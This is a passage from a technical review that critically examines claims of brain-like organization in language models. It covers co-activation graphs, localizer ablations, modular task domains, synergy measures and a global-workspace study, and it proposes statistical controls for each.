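If features activated independently, a feature's expected total co-activation count would be nearly proportional to its own activation frequency, *p*ᵢ, because the summed frequencies of the other features are nearly the same for every feature. A feature that responds to a single word activates as often as that word appears, and word frequencies roughly follow a power law. A graph of raw co-activation counts could therefore have scale-free hubs even if the features were independent. Comparing each count with the number expected by chance, as Shilov and colleagues did for neurons, removes this effect.

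The dissociation between structure and function is also hard to interpret within a single layer. In a brain, it can mean that two regions have correlated signals without a direct connection. Features in the same transformer layer are never directly connected, so some dissociation is inevitable. A researcher could instead define structure by, for example, the similarity of the features' output vectors, but this measure would no longer correspond to nerve fibres.

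Deng and Jin also report a fractal exponent of about 1.35. Researchers calculate such an exponent by covering the graph with groups of nearby nodes, called boxes, and counting how many boxes they need as the boxes get larger. With an exponent of 1.35, doubling the box size reduces the number of boxes by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 2 for a chain and 4 for a square grid. The exponent applies only at scales smaller than a community. If the communities are only a few steps across, the exponent is based on only a few box sizes, and other curves might fit equally well.

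The graph may also describe the text as much as the model. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) distinguishes a co-occurrence graph, which shows which concepts tend to appear together in a collection of texts, from a mechanism graph. The mechanism graph relies on a transcoder placed between two sets of sparse-autoencoder features. It connects an earlier feature to a later one when the transcoder appears to read the first and write the second on a particular passage. A co-activation graph is closer to a co-occurrence graph. It may connect features for "enzyme" and "protein" only because biology texts contain both words.

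A language model with random weights would be a helpful control, but researchers would need to train new transcoders for it. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a transcoder trains on up to billions of tokens while the language model's weights stay fixed. A control that needs less compute is to build a graph linking words that appear close together in the same million tokens, then calculate the same statistics. If the word graph also has all four properties, finding them in the model is not evidence that training gave it a cortical organization.

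*A Path Already Walked* proposes stricter criteria for claims of brain-like organization, with the graph's density fixed in advance and null graphs that preserve the order of the layers. Under these criteria, the small-world claim fails if the small-world index is no higher than in the null graphs and the hubs do not improve predictions of the model's behaviour beyond those from single units. The paper has no experiments, but requiring a behavioural prediction is useful because an unusual graph structure may have no effect on what the model does.

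Other statistical comparisons need the same caution. Bhandari and colleagues compared their models with birds and octopuses without calculating the same measures for those animals. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues base their "synergistic core" on a measure of shared information, so testing it requires null models suited to that measure.

### Lobes of related features

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) draw a different comparison with the brain in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They grouped sparse-autoencoder features that tended to be active in the same passages, then examined whether the features in each group also had similar vectors. Features for mathematics and computer code, for example, formed what they call a lobe, by analogy with the functional lobes visible in fMRI images. The groups were much more concentrated in the model's vector space than they would be if the features' directions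 were random.

This shows that co-occurrence and vector direction are related, but the relation could arise without anything like a brain's lobes. Two features that are active on computer code tend to make similar next tokens more likely, so training may give them similar output vectors. Words that occur in similar contexts also tend to get similar vectors in word embeddings. Comparing the features with random directions does not rule out this simpler explanation.

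The result also does not show that the mathematics and code features have a separate function. To test that, researchers would have to disable these features and check whether the model loses mathematical ability but keeps other abilities, such as following a story.

### Localizers and selective damage

Two units may be active together because both help the model add numbers, or because both respond to words that often appear in arithmetic problems. Correlating the units' activity over ordinary text cannot distinguish between these explanations. Neuroscientists address a similar problem with localizers, which are experiments that compare two conditions chosen to differ mainly in the process of interest. For language, they may compare real sentences with lists of non-words.

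The contrast identifies candidate units, and ablation tests whether the model depends on them. Showing specialization also requires comparing how ablating different sets of units affects different tasks. If ablating set A impairs grammar but not arithmetic, and ablating set B impairs arithmetic but not grammar, general damage is unlikely to explain both results. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

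In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the language localizer to 18 models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They counted each residual dimension after each transformer block as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in Llama-3-8B. They ranked the units by a *t*-test between the two conditions, so a unit ranked highly if it was reliably more active for sentences.

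They then ablated the top units in ten of the models and tested the models on grammar and general language understanding. Ablating the top 0.125% reduced performance by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With the top 1% ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" only with repetitions of "fool", whereas it completed the sentence normally with random units ablated.

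The selected units also responded to new material much like the human language network, which responds most to real sentences and least to unconnected non-words. The selected units were also more active for ordinary language than for arithmetic or C++ code, while random units had a different pattern. These results are better evidence of a preference for language than the original contrast alone, because the researchers did not use the new material to choose the units.

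The ablation is weaker evidence of specialization. As in the hub ablations, the random units did not have to match the selected ones in activation size, so massive activations could cause much of the collapse. AlKhamissi and colleagues also point out that a model without its language units cannot understand any task given in words. Damage to the human language network can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact, but this experiment could not show the same separation in a model.

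Their tests of other functions gave mixed results. For reasoning, they selected units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic problems, then tested whether ablating those units did more damage on difficult mathematics questions. It did in only three of ten models. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Four models showed evidence of specialized units.

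### Forty-six tasks and four domains

A more recent study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer division. It tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers associate these four areas with four different networks in the human brain.

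For each task, they wrote pairs of prompts with a small difference that changed the correct answer, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They scored every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient here is of the model's preference between the two answers, so a neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the difference and influences the answer. Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between tasks by intersection over union, as Liu and colleagues did for their networks.

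They then tested whether neurons selected for one task affected another. While the model processed an original prompt from the second task, they set the selected neurons to the values those neurons would have on the alternative prompt. The table shows the results averaged over all six models, with accuracy drops in percentage points.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop within domain | Drop in other domains |
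|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (20 tasks) | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language (8) | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning (9) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The separation between language and formal reasoning is a double dissociation, which co-activation cannot establish. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker, because the difference in its ablation results was not statistically significant. The evidence for physical reasoning falls between the two.

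The average drop is 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. About two thirds of the within-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, which includes close variants such as the same kind of addition written in digits and in words. Weighting the four domains equally would reduce the average within-domain drop to 19.1 points.

The size of the drops also depends on the replacement values. Activity from the alternative prompt removes the original information and also adds information that favours the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the neurons' activity with its mean reduced accuracy by 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language, and less than 2 for physical and social reasoning. The drops in other domains were only about 0.6 points, so some selectivity remained. But the model could evidently do most of the tasks without the specific information in these neurons.

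The division between domains is also less clear-cut than the word "modular" suggests. An average overlap of 12.9% within domains means that two tasks share about 23% of their selected neurons, and an overlap of 3.0% across domains means that they share about 6%. Random sets would share only 0.1%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance predicts. The division is strongest among the most influential neurons. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, tasks shared about 25% within domains and 19% across them.

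### What the neurons have in common

Tasks within a domain often have similar prompts as well as similar computations. For instance, seven of the physical reasoning tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues therefore tested whether prompt similarity could explain the neuron overlap. They sorted the tasks into four groups, once by neuron overlap and once by sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of whole sentences. They then used the adjusted Rand index to measure how closely each grouping matched the intended domains. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for sentence embeddings.

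Prompt similarity still seems to explain part of the pattern. In a regression, the effect of sharing a domain was between 0.38 and 0.47 when the researchers controlled for similarity with three simpler measures, and 0.14 when they used sentence embeddings. An even better measure might reduce the effect further.

Han and colleagues also repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which did well on the language tasks but failed the reasoning ones. They found only a division between language and everything else, and concluded that the finer division depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. However, GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts in a reasoning pair. If a model barely distinguishes two prompts, its scores provide little information about any division, including one based on topic or answer format.

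A stronger test would separate the topic from the computation. An arithmetic problem could involve people's feelings, and a question about feelings could contain numbers that are irrelevant to the answer. If the neurons specialize in computation, the model should use the same neurons for the arithmetic problem about feelings as for other arithmetic. The test should also vary the answers, because neurons that favour number words in general would affect many arithmetic tasks even if they played no part in calculating the result.

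The comparison with the brain needs separate evidence. Many of the 46 tasks have never been used in a brain-imaging experiment, and Han and colleagues describe the tasks' assignments to brain networks as hypotheses. Scanning people's brains while they respond to the same prompts would show whether tasks with similar neurons in the models also activate the same brain regions.

Han and colleagues argue that their results help explain why modules arise. According to one theory, brains separate functions because using fewer neurons for each task saves energy. Nothing in a language model's training objective penalizes active neurons, so specialization does not seem to require pressure to save energy. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons may instead keep tasks from interfering with each other during processing and learning.

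The similarity between brains and models has been compared to convergent evolution, as when bats and whales independently developed echolocation. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so the two systems are not fully independent. Human writing often treats mathematics, physical objects and social life separately, and a model could learn this division from the text. The similarity would still be evidence that modules can form without energy costs, but weaker evidence that intelligent systems in general tend to develop these particular modules.

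The difference from the earlier localizer study may come partly from the method. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units by activity, while Han and colleagues also required them to influence the answer. Shilov and colleagues found that selecting by activity alone missed most of the useful groups of neurons. But Han and colleagues also used larger models, different units and different tasks, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most.

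### Searching for aphasia

Lesions can make a model produce errors like those of people with brain damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) examines two forms of aphasia, a loss of language ability. People with Broca's aphasia have difficulty with grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia may speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers searched for lesions that produced these symptoms when a model told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich.

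CLAMP, a method for lesioning attention heads, produced the intended type of aphasia in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target. In a larger set of 11 models, it succeeded in 54 of 66. Human experts agreed with an automatic classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers, so the symptoms were not just an artefact of the classifier.

The search's success does not show that the models have counterparts of the damaged brain regions, because a search over many heads may find a combination that imitates a symptom for a different reason. The match would be more convincing if a lesion selected on the Cinderella story produced the same symptoms on new tasks and other lesions of similar size did not.

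### Predicting brain activity

The remaining claim concerns activity over time. In *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024; not the team that studied massive activations) used four models to predict fMRI recordings of 59 people listening to a story. The models were Llama 1, 2 and 3 and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions.

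The researchers recorded the MLP outputs of all layers and averaged them over the words spoken during each brain scan, which gave a time series for each unit. They then blurred each series to imitate the slow blood response. They summarized all the series with 64 recurring patterns, called atoms, and assigned each unit to its most important atom. The atoms explained about 50% of the variance in the Llama models' activity and 60% in BERT's.

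Finally, they fitted each voxel's signal as a weighted sum of the atoms. Each atom's weights formed a map of the brain, which they compared with 17 known functional networks. One atom in Llama 3, for example, had positive weights in the language network and negative weights in part of the visual cortex. The Llama models fitted the recordings better than BERT did.

Sun and colleagues do not describe testing the fit on new recordings, so part of it may be due to chance. If a recording contained 300 independent scans of noise, ordinary regression on 64 unrelated series would explain about 21% of its variance on average. Their method penalizes large weights, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. The maps are more reliable, because they tested whether the weights were consistent across people, and noise should be independent from one person to another.

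They also argue that more advanced models organize their units better. As evidence, they selected atoms with positive visual and negative language activity and correlated them with each other within each model. The standard deviation of these correlations fell from 0.21 in BERT to 0.02 in Llama 3. But BERT had five such atoms and Llama 3 had only three, so the 0.02 is based on three correlations. They interpret Llama 3's average correlation of 0.24 as a balance between shared and distinct functions, but almost any moderate correlation would fit that description.

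### The shared-stimulus objection

Even accurate predictions on new recordings would not show that a model and a brain process language in the same way. Both receive the same story, so a model unit and a voxel that both vary with some property of it, such as the length of the current sentence, will correlate even if they have nothing else in common, just as two units with a shared input do.

This objection applies to Sun and colleagues' maps. The weights were consistent across 59 people, which shows that the brain responses follow the story. But everyone heard the same story, so its pauses, loudness, word frequency and topic could all link an atom to the same brain regions in every person. An untrained model would again be a useful control.

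AlKhamissi and colleagues used a stricter test. They predicted held-out brain responses from small groups of units, and the language-selective units did better than random groups of the same size. This rules out the possibility that any units in the model would work equally well. But units that respond strongly to real sentences may simply carry more information about the words. Also, in one of the two datasets, people read short passages one sentence at a time. If sentences from the same passage appear in both the training and test data, a predictor can gain accuracy by recognizing the passage.

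To address the objection, a researcher can first predict the recordings from simple properties of the text, then measure how much adding the model improves predictions on entirely new passages. It also helps to choose sentences for which the model and the simple properties predict different recordings. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) is suitably cautious about successful predictions, concluding that the model's representations correspond to some extent, but not one to one, with those in the human language network.

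### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

A deeper problem with all these methods is that researchers usually do not know how the system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

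When Jonas and Kording disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need and the others did not. The usual reasoning about lesions would wrongly suggest that the processor has transistors for Donkey Kong. They also looked at correlations between transistors, Granger causality and the average activity of whole regions. These analyses found structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

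The comparison between a chip and a brain has limits. A chip has little redundancy, so losing one transistor can stop a program, while a brain often keeps working after losing many neurons. Three games are also a poor substitute for the controlled tasks that neuroscientists design. The methods were partly successful, since one of them identified the processor's clock signal. The experiment shows that these methods can produce plausible but misleading findings, though it does not show how often they do so in brain research.

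Language models have some of a brain's redundancy, but researchers can inspect every part of them, as they can with a chip. Han and colleagues also guarded better against the Donkey Kong mistake by selecting neurons on one task and testing them on others. Even so, neurons that perform a simple operation shared by many arithmetic tasks could look like a network for formal reasoning.

Researchers can test the connectivity methods in the same way, by building small transformers whose weights carry out a known program. They can then compare any hubs, communities or functional networks the methods find with the program's steps.

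## Measuring integration

Some of the strongest claims about brain-like models concern integration, the combining of information from different parts of a system. Researchers use the word for at least four things: statistical dependence between units, short paths in a graph, synergy, and causal irreducibility. Measures of these can give completely different results, even for a system of three units.

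### Copies and exclusive-or

Suppose units A and B each have the value 0 or 1, and a third unit computes an output from them. In the copy system, a coin flip sets A, B always equals A, and the output repeats that value. In the XOR system, separate coin flips set A and B, and the output is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Measure | Copy system | XOR system |
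|---|---|---|
| Correlation between A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation of the output with A or B | 1 | 0 |
| Global efficiency of the correlation graph | 1 | 0 |
| Information about the output in A alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information about the output in B alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information about the output in A and B together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The correlation graph of the copy system connects all three units, although A or B alone would be enough to compute the output. The graph of the XOR system has no edges, although the output depends on both inputs. Correlation graphs are therefore an unreliable measure of whether a system integrates its inputs.

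The last three rows use mutual information, *I*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources have about a target into four parts:

*I*(A, B; Y) = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

Redundancy is information that each source carries on its own, and synergy is information available only from both together. The copy system has one bit of redundancy and no synergy, and the XOR system has the reverse. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) call redundancy "integration as oneness" and synergy "integration as cooperation". They point out that cloned or perfectly synchronized parts can provide only redundant information.

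In most systems the split is less obvious. The information in A alone equals redundancy plus the part unique to A, and the same holds for B. Together with the equation for the total information, this gives three equations for four unknowns, so another rule is needed. A common one, minimum mutual information (MMI), sets redundancy equal to the smaller of *I*(A; Y) and *I*(B; Y). If the output is 1 only when A and B are both 1, each input alone provides 0.31 bits and both together provide 0.81 bits. MMI then gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy.

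### Causal irreducibility

Causal irreducibility is the central idea of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed as a theory of consciousness. Roughly, the theory measures how much influence a system loses over its own states when one cuts it where the loss is smallest.

For example, two units might start with independent coin flips and swap values at every step. The pair's current state completely predicts its next state, giving two bits of information. A unit's current value gives no information about its own next value, so cutting the links between the units loses both bits. The pair is therefore irreducible, even though each unit only copies the other and neither combines any information.

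Conversely, the XOR system has synergy but no integrated information, because its signals flow only one way. The theory assigns zero to any such system, including a single forward pass through a transformer, however its attention heads interact. Generated tokens feed back into the model, but whether that loop counts depends on how one defines the system, and the theory applies to physical hardware rather than to a program. The calculation is also impossible at this scale, because it requires finding the least damaging way to divide the system, and there are about 10⁴³ ways to divide GPT-2's 144 heads into two groups.

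Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) extends partial information decomposition to two moments in time. It describes statistical relations between recorded signals, so despite the similar name, a high synergy score from ΦID does not mean that a system has much integrated information in Tononi's sense.

### A synergistic core in the brain

The idea of looking for synergy in language models comes from brain imaging. *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) split the functional interactions between brain regions into redundant and synergistic parts. Redundant interactions were mostly associated with sensory and motor processing, in modules whose regions have strong physical connections. Synergistic interactions were associated with complex cognition and with networks that span several modules.

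According to *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, synergy was highest in association cortex at the front and sides of the brain, including the default mode network, while redundancy was highest in the primary sensory and motor areas. The human brain also used synergy more than the brains of other primates. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* reports that the share of synergistic interactions was higher in humans than in macaques, while the share of redundant ones was about the same. Luppi and colleagues found that the high-synergy regions were those that expanded most during human evolution.

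### Synergy among attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Shanahan and colleagues applied this method to language models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families. For each of 60 prompts, they used the norms of heads or experts over 100 generated tokens as the time series.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then applied ΦID to every pair of heads. ΦID measures how well the two heads' values at one token predict their values at the next, and divides this information into 16 parts according to how the heads carry it at each token. They used two of these parts. Persistent redundancy is information that each head carries on its own at both tokens. Persistent synergy is information that only the pair carries at both tokens. Suppose two heads switch on and off at random, except that if their states match at one token, they also match at the next, and if they differ, they also differ at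 the next. Neither head's history alone predicts anything, but together the heads carry forward one bit of information, which is whether their states match.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used these values to rank the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. The synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers, and the redundant ones in the early and late layers. Randomly initialized networks did not have this pattern, and in Pythia-1B it emerged during training. The researchers compare the early layers with sensory cortex, the middle layers with association cortex and the late layers with motor cortex.

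They also treated the pairwise scores as two weighted graphs. The synergy graph had higher global efficiency and the redundancy graph had higher modularity, as in the brain.

The "synergistic heads" lie in the same part of the network across several model families, and this placement results from training. The consistency across families makes the pattern harder to dismiss as an accident of one architecture. The existence of such heads is not a finding in itself, because any ranking has a top half. How to interpret the pattern depends on what the synergy score measures.

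### What the synergy score can miss

The score counts only the information that two heads' current values give about their own next values. Suppose two heads produce independent random bits at every token, and an MLP neuron in a later layer computes their exclusive-or, which is the textbook example of synergy. The heads' values at one token don't predict their values at the next, so their persistent synergy is zero. The score can therefore miss the operation people usually mean when they say that a model combines information.

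A pairwise measure also misses synergy among three or more heads. If an output is 1 whenever an odd number of three random bits are 1, any two of the bits provide no information about it. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* reports groups of brain regions with this kind of higher-order synergy, which pairwise functional connectivity cannot detect. Riedl and Rosas explain that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources, which is a practical reason to work with pairs. But pairwise scores describe how common pairwise synergy is, rather than how the whole model integrates information.

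The score can also miss integration because the norm ignores direction. Suppose two heads each write vectors of constant length, and the directions of both vectors together determine the next word. Their recorded activity is constant, so the score is again zero.

### Synergy without interaction

More seriously, the score can be high even when heads do not interact. Consider two independent coins that keep their values from one moment to the next, and treat the pair's next state as the target. Each coin provides one bit of information about the target, for a total of two. Each bit would naturally count as unique to its coin, but MMI compares only amounts of information, so it counts one bit as redundant. That leaves nothing unique to either coin, so the other bit has to be synergy.

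Riedl and Rosas report that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used MMI, and Rosas is a co-author of both papers. The methods section of the language-model study, however, gives an older rule, which compares the two sources separately for each value of the target. Both rules give the same answer for the two coins. Riedl and Rosas describe MMI as standard for normally distributed variables. They say it may be unsuitable for other variables, but can still serve as an upper bound on redundancy. Overestimating redundancy overestimates synergy by the same amount.

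In ΦID the effect is larger. Suppose that two heads have normally distributed activity, that each correlates with its own previous value at *r*, and that they correlate with each other at *c* only because both partly follow a shared signal. If this signal is as persistent as the rest of their activity, then under MMI

persistent redundancy = *q* and persistent synergy = 2*m* − *q*

where *m* = −½ log₂(1 − *r*²) is the information each head has about its own next value, and *q* = −½ log₂(1 − *r*²*c*²) is the information it has about the other's.

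| Correlation with own previous value | Correlation between heads | Persistent synergy | Persistent redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.42 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.47 bits | 0 bits |

Neither head influences the other in any row. Yet a head whose activity changes slowly and correlates little with that of other heads will rank as highly synergistic. So the middle layers may stand out because their heads stay active over longer stretches of text and do different things from each other. That would be a real and interesting property of trained models, and it would explain why random networks lack the pattern, but it would not show that these heads integrate information.

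A researcher could separate the two explanations by shifting each head's series by a different number of tokens, as in the null models for slowly varying series. This keeps each head's own persistence but removes any relation between heads. If the middle layers still rank as synergistic, the ranking does not depend on interaction. A useful second check would be to repeat the analysis with a redundancy rule that assigns no synergy to the two coins.

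### Efficiency without communication

The graph results have a similar weakness. *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast between an efficient synergy graph and a modular redundancy graph, and it gives an explicit formula for efficiency. An edge of weight *w* has length 1/*w*, and efficiency is again the average inverse path length.

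Two heads joined by an edge are at most 1/*w*ᵢⱼ apart, so efficiency is at least the average weight. Doubling every weight doubles the efficiency without changing the pattern of connections. A synergy graph may therefore be more efficient than a redundancy graph just because its values are larger. Modularity doesn't have this problem, because doubling every weight doesn't change it.

Each edge in this graph measures the synergy between two heads. As in a correlation graph, information does not pass along the edges, so a short path is not a route for it. A path might also run from layer 30 to layer 3 and then to layer 20, although signals cannot travel from a later layer to an earlier one while the model processes a token. To measure communication, a researcher would have to change one head's output and measure how much another's changes.

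Persistence alone could produce both graph results. If heads are independent, the synergy of a pair is twice the *m* of the less persistent head. An edge between two heads with *m* = 0.3 then has weight 0.6, and a head with *m* = 0.1 has edges of weight 0.2 to both. Persistent heads form a dense core and the others connect weakly to every head, so the graph has little modularity. Redundancy behaves more like correlation, so heads that follow the same signal form a cluster.

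### Ablation and reinforcement learning

The interventions don't depend on the graph. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and found that the model's predictions changed more than when they ablated heads in random order. Performance on math also fell disproportionately. They link this to synergy being fragile, since information that two sources carry only together is lost when either is removed, while redundant information survives the loss of one copy.

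The effect of ablating synergistic heads first may be due to their depth rather than their synergy. These heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so ablating them first mostly damages the middle of the model, while a random order spreads the damage over all layers. The middle layers may matter more for reasons unrelated to synergy. The simplest control is to divide the heads within each layer into a more synergistic half and a less synergistic half and ablate one half or the other, so that both sets have the same number of heads at every depth. The heads should also be matched for output size, as in a test of hubs.

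Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained half of the attention heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. They trained the synergistic half, the redundant half or a random half, with five runs of 5,000 steps for each. They tested six checkpoints from every run and reported the best.

The synergistic half scored highest, with a Hedges' *g* of about 1.4 against random heads and about 5.0 against redundant heads. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples. It does not measure how many more problems a model solved. With five runs per group, a *g* of 1.4 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary *t*-test, so the advantage over random heads is not very secure. The advantage over redundant heads is far too large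 to be chance.

When Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used supervised training on worked solutions instead, the choice of heads made no difference. They connect this to an earlier finding that supervised training encourages memorization while reinforcement learning encourages generalization, and they argue that the synergistic core is important for generalization. But the training and test problems came from the same collection, so the experiment did not test whether the models could apply what they learned to a different kind of problem.

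Depth could also explain this result. The redundant half consists mainly of heads in the early and late layers, so the experiment may show only that reinforcement learning works better on the middle layers of this model. Choosing half of the heads within each layer would control for depth here too. If training the more synergistic half of each layer still worked better, the score would be useful for deciding which heads to train, regardless of what it measures.

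### Easy and difficult questions

Zhang and colleagues computed the same two ΦID scores, also from head norms, for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. They call persistent synergy "abstraction" and persistent redundancy "memory". When Qwen3-8B-Base worked on grade-school mathematics problems, abstraction dominated in layers 11 to 23 and memory dominated in the layers before and after. Their abstract is worded much like that of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, whom they do not cite, and their method has the same weaknesses. Their results are therefore not clearly an independent confirmation.

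Zhang and colleagues' new claim is that the two types of head undergo a physical phase transition as questions get harder. In a plot of functional similarity, the heads were mixed together on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, but formed separate clusters on the harder ARC Challenge. Two levels of difficulty cannot show a transition, because any difference between two datasets would look the same. They would need to test questions of similar length and topic that gradually increase in difficulty, and find a point at which the heads suddenly separate.

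They also argue that the model saves energy on easy questions, as a brain does. Their measure of energy is

(‖*x*ₗ‖ / ‖*x*ₗ₋₁‖) · (1 − cos(*x*ₗ, *x*ₗ₋₁))

where *x*ₗ is the vector at layer *l* and the cosine measures how similar its direction is to that of the vector one layer earlier. This describes how much a layer changes the vector. It is not the energy the computer uses, because each layer of these models performs the same multiplications for an easy token as for a hard one.

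They report that ablating abstraction heads caused a "performance crash of up to 400 percent", far more than ablating memory heads or random heads did. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the figure must refer to something else, such as an increase in perplexity. Like Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, they used ablation in a random order as the baseline, rather than ablation of other heads from the same layers.

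### What a workspace requires

Even perfect evidence of synergy would leave open whether a model has anything like a connective core or a global workspace. Shanahan's account of the core implies that a study has to show three things beyond the existence of hubs:

- **Competition for access.** Only a little information can enter at once, and one item keeps others out.
- **Broadcast.** What enters becomes available to many different processes.
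- **Causal reach.** Changing the contents changes what those processes do.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, describe the competition in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). When a person becomes aware of a stimulus, activity suddenly amplifies itself after about a quarter of a second and spreads through much of the brain, which they call ignition. A slightly weaker stimulus causes activity in specialized regions that soon dies away. At the threshold, the same image can lead to either outcome on different trials.

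Neither a hub in a correlation graph nor a high synergy score establishes any of these three things. A team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested them differently, starting with what a model can express in words.

### From words to a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer *l* they calculated

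*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_*l*,*t*]

The Jacobian lens uses a matrix, *J*ₗ, that gives the average effect of a small change in the residual stream at layer *l* and token *t* on the final layer at the same or any later token *t*′. Averaging over tokens and 1,000 texts makes the result reflect a general disposition to say a word, not its use in one context. Multiplying *J*ₗ by the matrix that converts the final vector into word scores gives one direction per vocabulary token. The "J-space" consists of the activity that a small number of these directions, usually up to 25, can represent at once.

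To test whether these directions causally affect the model's answers, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport. Just before it answered, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. They then split each concept's full vector into its J-space part, which contained only 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%.

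The method selects directions by their effect on words, which builds in some link to speech, so effects on other tasks are more informative. When the Spanish direction was swapped for the French one while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language, "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the former currency, but it kept writing fluent Spanish. The model could use the same content to answer several kinds of question, but did not use it in automatically predicting the next word.

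Removing the J-space had similarly selective effects. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy to near zero on questions that require two steps of unspoken reasoning, but hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Accuracy on mathematics problems also fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text. If earlier researchers' tests required little unspoken reasoning, this may help explain why they could remove whole middle layers from a model with little loss, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest.

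### Broadcast and competition in Claude

To test broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each MLP block responds to a J-space direction compared with a random one. In the middle of the model, the response to the J-space direction was about ten times as strong. Part of this difference probably also follows from how J-space is defined, since later layers are likely to amplify directions that have a large effect on the output.

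Their test of attention heads is more independent. They found the 1% of middle-layer heads that copy J-space directions most faithfully between tokens, and ablated them. As a control, they ablated an equal number of random heads from the same layers, a comparison the synergy studies lack. They planted a concept in the model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Ablating the copying heads reduced the rate at which it named the concept from 54% to 9%, while ablating the random heads did not reduce it. In ordinary text, ablating the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the control.

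The evidence for competition is mixed. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six were present in the J-space at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 words were present after Claude had read the first few, including animals it had not yet read. The model seems to represent the category rather than the separate items. A new category pushed out the old one within a few words.

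To look for ignition, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activity changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to its pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This result does not depend on the Jacobian lens. However, any network that has to settle on one of two interpretations may develop a sharp boundary, so the test does not show that the two countries competed for a shared, limited space.

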